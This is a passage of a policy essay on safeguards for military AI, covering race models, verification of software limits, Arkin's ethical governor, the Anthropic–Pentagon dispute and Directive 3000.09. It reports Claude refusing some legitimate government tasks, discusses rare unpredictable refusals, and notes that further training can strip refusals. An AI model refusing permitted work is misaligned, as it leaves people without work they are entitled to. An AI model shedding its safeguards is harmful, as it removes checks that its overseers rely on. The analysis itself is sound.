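In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the model to two states building a dangerous military technology and adds luck. Luck matters less when the race's decisiveness, m, is higher. A state that leads by 0.2 after subtracting safety wins 60 percent of the time if m is 2 and 98 percent if m is 20.

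This change partly reverses the result about information. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races it reduces the danger, because states often discover that they are far apart and compete less. An advantage in drone software is probably less decisive, since in Ukraine the other side changes its jammers or camouflage within months. If so, openness between rivals should on balance protect safeguards. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's precautions also affect the risk, which applies to weapons because both armies field them.

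Other models predict restraint if the danger is great enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion for two states developing superintelligence. When the states are nearly equal and fear each other more than they fear losing control of the AI, both race. As the perceived cost of losing control rises, a pause becomes possible if each trusts the other, and eventually each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. At intermediate levels, the leader may pause while the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

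Falling behind does not necessarily make a state reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state will not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

These hopeful results hold only if the potential disaster is large enough to outweigh the military gain. Losing control of a superintelligence or of nuclear weapons could be that serious, but a small drone hitting the wrong truck is not. The models therefore give more reason to expect restraint with the most dangerous systems than with the cheap weapons that armies buy by the thousand.

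### Is there an arms race at all?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, rejects the term "arms race" for military AI. His 2021 paper, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who looked for abnormal growth in defence spending. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25. Scharre concludes that military AI does not meet this test. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and called the contest an "adoption competition", won by whoever works out how to use the technology.

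Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or some 31 percent a year. But Wallace's test concerns total defence spending, and a small item can grow quickly without changing the total much.

Scharre is right about the spending, but the second premise doesn't depend on it. Removing a safeguard may cost nothing, so two armies could remove human approval from their drones without increasing their budgets. Scharre himself fears an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates because the other has become faster. He also warns that the mere perception of a race can lead competitors to skimp on testing.

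That perception can be badly wrong. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but Albert Einstein later wrote that, had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb" (quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues). Such errors are more likely with software. A government can count a rival's tanks, but Scharre sees no good way to compare two swarming algorithms other than by fighting. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* also asks how anyone would measure who is ahead.

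Some people who describe a rival's progress also profit from the alarm this causes. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House committee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won several lucrative defence contracts. The claim may have been sincere, but a state that tries to match its rival relies on such reports to judge what the rival is doing.

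### What each side wants from the other

Each state has a strong interest in its rival keeping human control. In the table, A loses 2 units if B removes its safeguard while A keeps its own. A also has reason to fear B's accidents. For example, a faulty Chinese drone could sink an American ship and start a war that Beijing never wanted. States have cooperated with enemies for such reasons before, and some have made pledges about human control of nuclear launch.

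But wanting the rival to keep its safeguards gives a state no reason to keep its own, unless it can trade one for the other. *The IAEA Solution* describes one possible trade, in which the lagging state gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Because both sides gain from continuing, the pact can hold without outside enforcement.

Cooperation between states has been modest. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The agreement includes a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The channel could help a government explain an accident before the other side retaliates, but it doesn't limit either side's weapons. Within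 a week President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

### Why software limits are hard to verify

Under a Cold War treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this case to show that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that independent experts can check, but AI has no equivalent.

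Two drones can be identical except for one setting, which decides whether a drone waits for approval before it strikes. To verify that setting, an inspector would have to read the code, confirm that the drone runs it and make sure nobody replaces it afterwards. The owner has good reason to refuse, because the code would show an enemy how to jam or deceive the drone. Watching the drone in combat wouldn't reveal the setting, because a strike looks the same whether or not somebody approved it.

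A drone's hardware gives only limited evidence of whether a human approves its strikes. Russia's V2U drones had no link to an operator, which showed that nobody was approving their strikes. An antenna would not have proved that somebody was, because a drone can carry a radio and still strike without an operator's approval.

Much of the current work on verifying AI agreements focuses on detecting large collections of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that inspectors could detect a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Detecting such facilities could help limit the training of the largest models, but it would not help inspectors find the AI on a drone, which needs only one small computer.

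Slow detection weakens an agreement, and the original table can be used to calculate the effect. If its numbers are yearly payoffs, ignoring accidents, and the victim removes its own safeguards once it discovers the cheating, an honest state gets 3 a year, while a cheat gets 4 a year until discovery and 2 a year afterwards. Cheating therefore gives a higher total if it stays hidden for more than half of the remaining rivalry. That threshold is five years in a rivalry that both sides expect to last ten. In a war they expect to last one year, it is six months, or less if the hidden advantage wins the war outright. An agreement that is stable in peacetime can therefore fail during a war.

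Formal models support the same conclusion. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its progress. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm facing a high risk wants to stop only if the other does, and poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an agreement to pause AI development holds only as long as each country can still respond to a rival's secret advance.

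With weapons, a state might be able to respond quickly to a rival's cheating. If its own drones have a tested autonomous mode, it could switch that mode on soon after catching the rival, which leaves the rival less to gain from cheating. But having the mode ready also makes the state's own safeguard much easier to remove.

Sceptics think such agreements would favour whichever state is behind. NIPP, an American national security institute, argues that China knows it lags in advanced models and chips, and gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. American officials who believe this will suspect a trick even if a Chinese offer is sincere.

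### What the three governments say about matching

American policy is the most explicit in leaving room for full autonomy. Scharre points out that official policy does not require a human in the loop, although senior officers often talk as if it did. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the revised targeting doctrine lists rivals' progress as a possible reason for full autonomy.

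Chinese statements combine support for a narrow ban with a determination to catch up militarily. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China described the weapons of concern as having several features at once, including that nobody can stop them after launch. A drone with a working abort switch would fall outside that description. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said that intelligent warfare is "on the horizon" and that its military still lags far behind the world's leading forces.

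Russia has said little beyond its position at the UN that each state should decide the form of human control. In 2017, though, Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world".

These statements leave governments free to remove a safeguard because a rival has done so, but none commits a government to doing it. This fits the version of the table in which a state watches its rival and responds.

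The war in Ukraine is the nearest thing to a test. A year and a half after Russia began to drop human approval by fielding the V2U drone, people still chose the targets for nearly all of Ukraine's strikes. Weak software may explain much of that restraint, but Russia's move alone did not lead Ukraine to drop human approval too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, treats the war as proof that competition overwhelms restraint, because both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. That increase doesn't show whether either side removed safeguards.

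## Limits built in or imposed by the company that makes the AI

The third premise is that a government wanting to match a less restrained rival has a way to remove its own safeguards. Limits that come from the AI's maker seem the easiest to remove, since the military is the maker's customer and can insist on a different product.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known coded limit in the late 2000s with US Army funding. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires, and it blocks firing by default.

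When the robot proposes an attack, the governor collects sensor and mission data about the target and its surroundings. It compares this evidence with coded constraints from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A constraint can be a prohibition, such as a ban on attacking a hospital, or an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy vehicles inside a set zone. The governor blocks any attack that would break a prohibition. It also blocks an attack on a legal target if no obligation calls for it. If the attack passes both tests, the governor searches for a weapon, an aim point and a firing position that keep the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the target's military value. If it finds no such combination, the robot does not fire.

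In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because the site is protected. He modelled the scene on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when American forces did not fire on what looked like a Taliban funeral.

The governor works only if the information it receives is accurate. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that no available sensor could reliably tell a combatant from a civilian. A governor would not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot's computer had classified the plane as a missile, and no rule prohibits firing at a missile.

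The operator can use one command to stop an attack that the governor has allowed. The operator can also force an attack that it has blocked, but Arkin wanted two people to authorise this and the system to record it. He had a good reason for including this override, since a person may have information the machine lacks, for instance that the "hospital" on its map closed last year and now houses a rocket battery.

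But a limit that its user can override does not bind a state. Two willing officers can authorize any shot, and the army that owns the robot can rewrite the constraints before launch. The governor makes a difference only when nobody has deliberately bypassed it. It can stop a malfunction or a lone soldier bent on revenge, and its record can help investigators. Armies want that protection, so military pressure gives them little reason to remove it.

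Crews might instead leave the governor in place but override it so often that it has little effect. Suppose it blocks 50 attacks in a month and 45 of those blocks are mistakes. A crew will learn that the governor is usually wrong and start overriding it by habit, including in the five cases where it was right. The coded limit is firmest when a drone has lost its radio link, because nobody can then override it.

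### Refusals trained into a model

The developer of a general-purpose AI model trains it on examples until it tends to decline certain requests. That tendency is spread through the model's billions of numbers rather than written as a list of constraints, so an operator can't remove it by switching off a single line. But anyone with a copy of those numbers can train the model further until it stops refusing.

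Trained refusals are also less exact than coded rules. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. The episode became evidence in the company's later dispute with the Pentagon. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the dispute in detail.

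According to the order, commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Training makes the model more likely to follow human values and intentions. Separate software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, had weaker monitoring software, which gave prompts a risk score but could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the policy by technical means.

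### The lawful-use term

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development among the permitted uses. From the start, the policy prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

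The Pentagon knew about the exclusions and for a long time did not treat them as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a lawful-use term, a contract clause that lets the military use an AI model for any lawful purpose, with no further limits from its maker. On 9 January 2026, in a memorandum on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that such a clause be included in any contract through which the department buys AI services. The order appeared under a heading that rejected "utopian idealism".

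A lawful-use term rules out very little in the use of autonomous weapons. The laws of war and the department's own rules still apply, but no American statute bans such weapons, and the US directive on them does not require a human in the loop.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He wrote that the company proposed the limits because it knew how its models fail, not because it wanted to second-guess military operations. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

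### The deadline

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to address sabotage of military computer systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

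The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that the company is too dangerous to use and the other that the state can't do without it. They still made sense as threats, because the state could get rid of the exclusions either by forcing the company to remove them or by no longer using it as a supplier.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

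The department issued the formal papers in early March, under two different laws. In a memorandum of 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

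### The Pentagon's case

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department does not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, Fox News reported. If that is true, excluding such weapons would not have stopped the military from doing anything it planned, and its fierce opposition to the exclusion needs another explanation.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department's main answer is that it, and not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform. Unlike Anthropic, the president and Congress answer to voters. This argument has force even for someone who likes Anthropic's two exclusions, because a company that can forbid the use of its AI in autonomous weapons could later forbid its use in defending a particular ally.

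Michael also raised a practical objection. He declared that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to an exclusion. A ship's crew with 5.8 seconds to judge an incoming missile would not have time to call. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy. Still, if a contract forbids something that an emergency might require, somebody has to be able to grant an exception, and in Michael's account that would be the company.

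An Anthropic executive spoke to a software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation, and defence officials took this as a sign that the company might object in the middle of a mission. According to RedState, the operation was the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the officials before the designations that Anthropic had no objection, and the government has not identified any step the company took to stop the operation.

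Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the point about dependence more moderately. He agreed that courts must be able to review national security claims, but argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the August judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

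These arguments justify refusing to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but they do much less to support barring a caterer or an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude in its own offices. Parnell's assurance is also weaker than it sounds, because "human involvement" could mean approving each attack or only programming a destination and launching the drone, as the Russian operators did at Zaporizhzhia.

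### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI's published account says that the agreement permits all lawful purposes, and that the military will not use the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would run its own safety software and keep its own security-cleared staff involved. Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted the lawful-use term for classified work a few days earlier, according to press reports. Google reportedly followed in April. Its contract is said to state that its models are not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but to give Google no veto over lawful military decisions.

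OpenAI's clause forbids what Pentagon policy forbids, so the Pentagon could loosen the clause by relaxing its policy, without negotiating with OpenAI. Anthropic's exclusion would have stayed in place until Anthropic agreed to change it.

In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost a major customer, and the comparison is less one-sided than he suggested. Anthropic's exclusions depended on the Pentagon honoring them. If OpenAI's software can block a request as it arrives, it could stop a misuse that Anthropic would never have heard about. But the software would also give the Pentagon what it said it feared from Anthropic, a tool that might refuse a request during an operation.

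### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the two laws have separate routes for appeals. Both cases are based on the same events but had opposite outcomes.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
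| Law | Section 3252, which Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military networks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the judges' view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
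| Result | The designation and the wider bans were unlawful | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

Lin found the government's evidence thin. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war or hide a backdoor in it. By August the government had backed away from that claim, because Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic. Officials tied that distrust to the company's public criticism, and Lin held that punishing a company for criticism violates the First Amendment. She also found that the Pentagon had acted without giving Anthropic a fair chance to respond.

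The government's later conduct also hurt its case. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Lin saw no explanation for why the government would want such help from a suspected saboteur.

Even so, her ruling did not restore Anthropic's exclusions. She wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The judges therefore disagreed about how harshly the government may treat a supplier that sets limits, but not about whether it may stop buying from that supplier.

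The D.C. Circuit majority held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but concluded that the act concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority also let Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. The majority saw no retaliation, noting that the Pentagon had kept seeking a deal after Anthropic published articles in favour of limits on AI.

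At the end of his opinion, Katsas wrote that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, and that an unconstrained one might hallucinate targets for lethal force. He took both dangers seriously and held that the president and the secretary must weigh them. The court therefore did not rule against Anthropic on whether Claude is fit to control weapons, but left that judgement to the official who had demanded the lawful-use term.

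Henderson thought that her colleagues had read the word "manipulate" out of context. Because it appears in a list beginning with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she read it as covering subversion or deceit, which does not describe a company openly enforcing known restrictions on its own product. She warned that a contractor will now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

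Military pressure also made the judges more reluctant to apply the law, which is one of the things that might hold a state back under the fourth premise. When the same panel refused to suspend the exclusion on 8 April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the September ruling excused the lack of advance notice partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

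The September ruling may not be final. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic would lift the exclusion order but would not oblige the Pentagon to sign a contract with the two exclusions in it.

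### Training as a supply-chain risk

The most consequential part of the D.C. Circuit's ruling for AI safeguards concerns training. Anthropic had shown that it had no access to Claude Gov after delivery. The majority held that Anthropic could still constrain the Pentagon's operations, because it decides how the model behaves when it trains it (Mondaq, 2026). Katsas wrote that because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contractual limits through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage".

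This can be true even though the California court found that the exclusions were purely contractual, because the two claims concern different versions of the model. An installed model does not change, so the exclusions for the Claude Gov already in use existed only in the contract. But the military would eventually replace it with a newer version, which Anthropic could train to refuse what the contract forbids.

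The Pentagon can test each new model before approving it, and Lin thought the government had not explained why this was insufficient. Part of the answer is that tests miss rare behaviour. If a model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of showing no refusals. But if the military then sends the model 50,000 requests a day, the model will refuse about five of them, and the military cannot know in advance which ones. Rao may have had a similar problem in mind when she called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

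The same arithmetic applies to rival models, because their developers also train them to refuse some requests, and they will also refuse unpredictably. It applies to other errors too. If a model mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier once in 10,000 images, the same test will probably miss that as well. Unpredictability is a reason for the Pentagon to distrust trained-in limits and an equally good reason for Anthropic not to let Claude fire weapons.

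The evidence of actual refusals was modest. MeriTalk reports that the majority relied on restrictions that had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer objects that Anthropic later resolved those problems. At least one of them, at the public health agency, involved the commercial model, not the one built for national security work.

Under the majority's reading, a developer's good intentions are no defence if a trained refusal disrupts what the government wants to do. National Law Review notes that the same reasoning could apply to a software company that cuts off customers who do not pay. For weapons, the more important example is a model trained to refuse to help plan an unlawful strike. A lawful-use term does not forbid such a refusal, since the strike is unlawful. But the model has to judge legality from a few paragraphs of text and will sometimes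 refuse a lawful strike by mistake. Even if no official orders the removal of safeguards, a developer that wants to keep its military contracts now has a strong incentive to train the model to refuse less often, which will probably reduce correct refusals as well as mistaken ones.

### What replacing Claude removed

The Pentagon removed Anthropic's exclusions by replacing the supplier, which is one way of removing a safeguard. It had a deal with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic, but the full switch was to take months because the department had built Claude into classified systems. Mondaq gives 30 September, seven months after the deadline, as the date for ending all work with Anthropic. The third premise therefore holds for limits in a contract, since the state had several ways to remove them and even the judge who ruled against it did not block the simplest one.

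Neither court's account indicates that the United States fielded an autonomous weapon as a result, or that it had one ready that needed Claude. The software that steers attack drones in Ukraine is not a general-purpose model like Claude, and Anthropic's exclusion applied only to its own products. The Pentagon could have built autonomous weapons throughout the dispute without Anthropic's permission. The restriction it removed covered a possible future use, and the department said it did not want the extreme form of that use.

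It is also less clear than the timing suggests that military pressure caused the removal. Hegseth's January memo came before the war with Iran, and the Pentagon's first demand came earlier still. Officials did mention American lives and readiness, but they talked at least as much about who is in charge, and even a government with no military rival might resent a supplier's veto. The dispute supports the third premise much better than the second.

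A maker's limit would be harder to remove if every capable supplier insisted on it, but the government needs only one that doesn't. If four companies could each do the work, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of insisting on the limit, there would be only a 41 percent chance that all four did. A government that switches suppliers loses the difference in quality between the best model and the best one it can get without the limit. In early 2026 the Pentagon evidently thought that difference was acceptable.

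The punishment makes companies even less likely to hold out, though it is hard to tell by how much. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Another company might conclude from that valuation that it could afford to refuse, but a smaller one with mostly military customers could not afford to.

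Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and so did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Their support did not change the outcome. A supplier's employees can make it awkward for their company to sign a lawful-use term, and serving officers can refuse to use a tool they distrust, but neither group can make the Pentagon keep a supplier it has decided to drop.

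## Limits a military sets for itself

A government that dislikes a supplier's limit has to find another supplier or force the first one to drop the limit. A military can remove its own rules more easily, because the department that must follow them also writes them, grants the exceptions and checks compliance. The third premise, that the state has the means to remove the safeguard, should therefore hold most easily here, and it mostly does. But the best-known American rule on autonomous weapons forbids much less than many people think, so there is less to remove.

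### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the US Department of Defense's rule on autonomous weapons. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central sentence requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

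The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often read it that way. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive allows autonomous weapons and sets out how to get one approved. A commander could meet its standard by choosing the area, hours and type of target before launch, even if nobody saw the particular truck that the weapon hit.

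The requirement's meaning depends mostly on the word "appropriate", and the requirement has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It could mean that a person approves each shot in a city but makes a single decision for a whole battle at sea.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. Its controls must show what it is doing and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A drone could hunt alone without violating the directive, as long as it stopped when its time window closed.

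### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it reaches the troops. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgement, that it accounts for the risk to bystanders, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If the military later makes substantial changes to the software, the targets or the setting, the weapon needs a new review.

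Several kinds of weapon are exempt. The directive distinguishes between attacks on people and attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment.

| Weapon | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|
| Drone whose operator picks each target, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor watches | No |
| The same gun set to fire by itself at people | Yes |
| Supervised system that shoots down drones attacking an uncrewed boat | No |
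| Drone that searches an area for vehicles and attacks them by itself | Yes |
| Non-lethal device that disables equipment without striking it | No |

The exemptions from human approval cover the defence of ships and bases against fast or massed attacks, where requiring approval would hinder a military most. They were part of the directive from the start rather than added during a war.

The review is an obstacle for everything else. If the Pentagon approved a drone to attack targets that an operator selects, a commander in the field may not let it choose its own targets without going back to the senior officials, even if the software could do it. The rule therefore forbids the easiest way to remove human approval, which is to change a setting at the front.

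### The waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", any of four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The paragraph allowing this does not define urgency, set an end date or require anyone to tell Congress, so outsiders might never learn of a waiver.

The waiver covers only the review, so the military must still test the weapon, obey the laws of war and leave room for human judgement. But during the review, someone outside the service that wants the weapon checks those things. Suppose that in the second week of a war, the Navy asks for a swarm that hunts missile launchers. With a waiver, the Navy would still have to test the swarm, but it would no longer have to satisfy the under secretary for policy that the tests were good enough.

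There is a good argument for such a clause. Two rounds of high-level approval may take months, and a desperate government might be tempted to abolish a rule that allowed no emergency exceptions. An expiry date would have kept the clause useful in emergencies while making it harder for an exception to become permanent.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September.

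No updated directive had become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new text without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine. In October, Georgetown University analyst Owen Daniels still described "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the department's term (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026).

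The president ordered that the new version ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. That instruction does not mention human judgement. Elsewhere the memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that fires by itself while a person watches would satisfy that definition.

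Readers drew opposite conclusions about the memorandum as a whole. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a retreat from the administration's hands-off approach and points to the demand for rigorous testing. The privacy group EPIC announced the memorandum under the headline *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) and dismissed its references to constitutional rights as lip service. Klare is right that the testing language is stronger than in earlier Trump administration statements, but many of the new restraints bind the companies that sell AI to the government. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

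The memorandum also allows exceptions to that last rule. An agency may keep an offending supplier for at most a year at a time, and its head must report the exception in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. No comparable time limit or reporting requirement applies when the deputy secretary waives review of an autonomous weapon.

Yearly revision could matter more than any single edit. More than ten years passed between the first version of the directive and the 2023 one. If officials reopen the text every year, they can loosen it in small steps that attract little attention, though they can also tighten it soon after an accident. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be outdated in six months, and that whoever writes it has to consider what adversaries are doing. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the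 2023 version, was less worried about the update, saying that the existing text was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons.

### Did a January memo delete the rule?

After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January memorandum on AI strategy had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment.

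The evidence is against this. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, the memorandum put the department on a "wartime footing" and set new timelines. The office's summary mentions no change to Directive 3000.09. In June, *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, still described the human judgement requirement as current policy. And the president would probably not have ordered an update to a rule whose core had already been removed.

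However, the memorandum may have weakened the rule indirectly. Under Directive 3000.09, AI in weapons must be consistent with the department's strategy for "Responsible AI", and the senior officials must verify this in their reviews. According to GAO, the January memorandum "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models without usage limits that could restrict lawful military applications. Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). A minister who redefines "responsible" in one document can change what reviewers check under another without amending it.

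### The targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, sets out how military staffs decide what to fire at. The new version describes today's weapons as "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates each action. It anticipates a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as "human on the loop".

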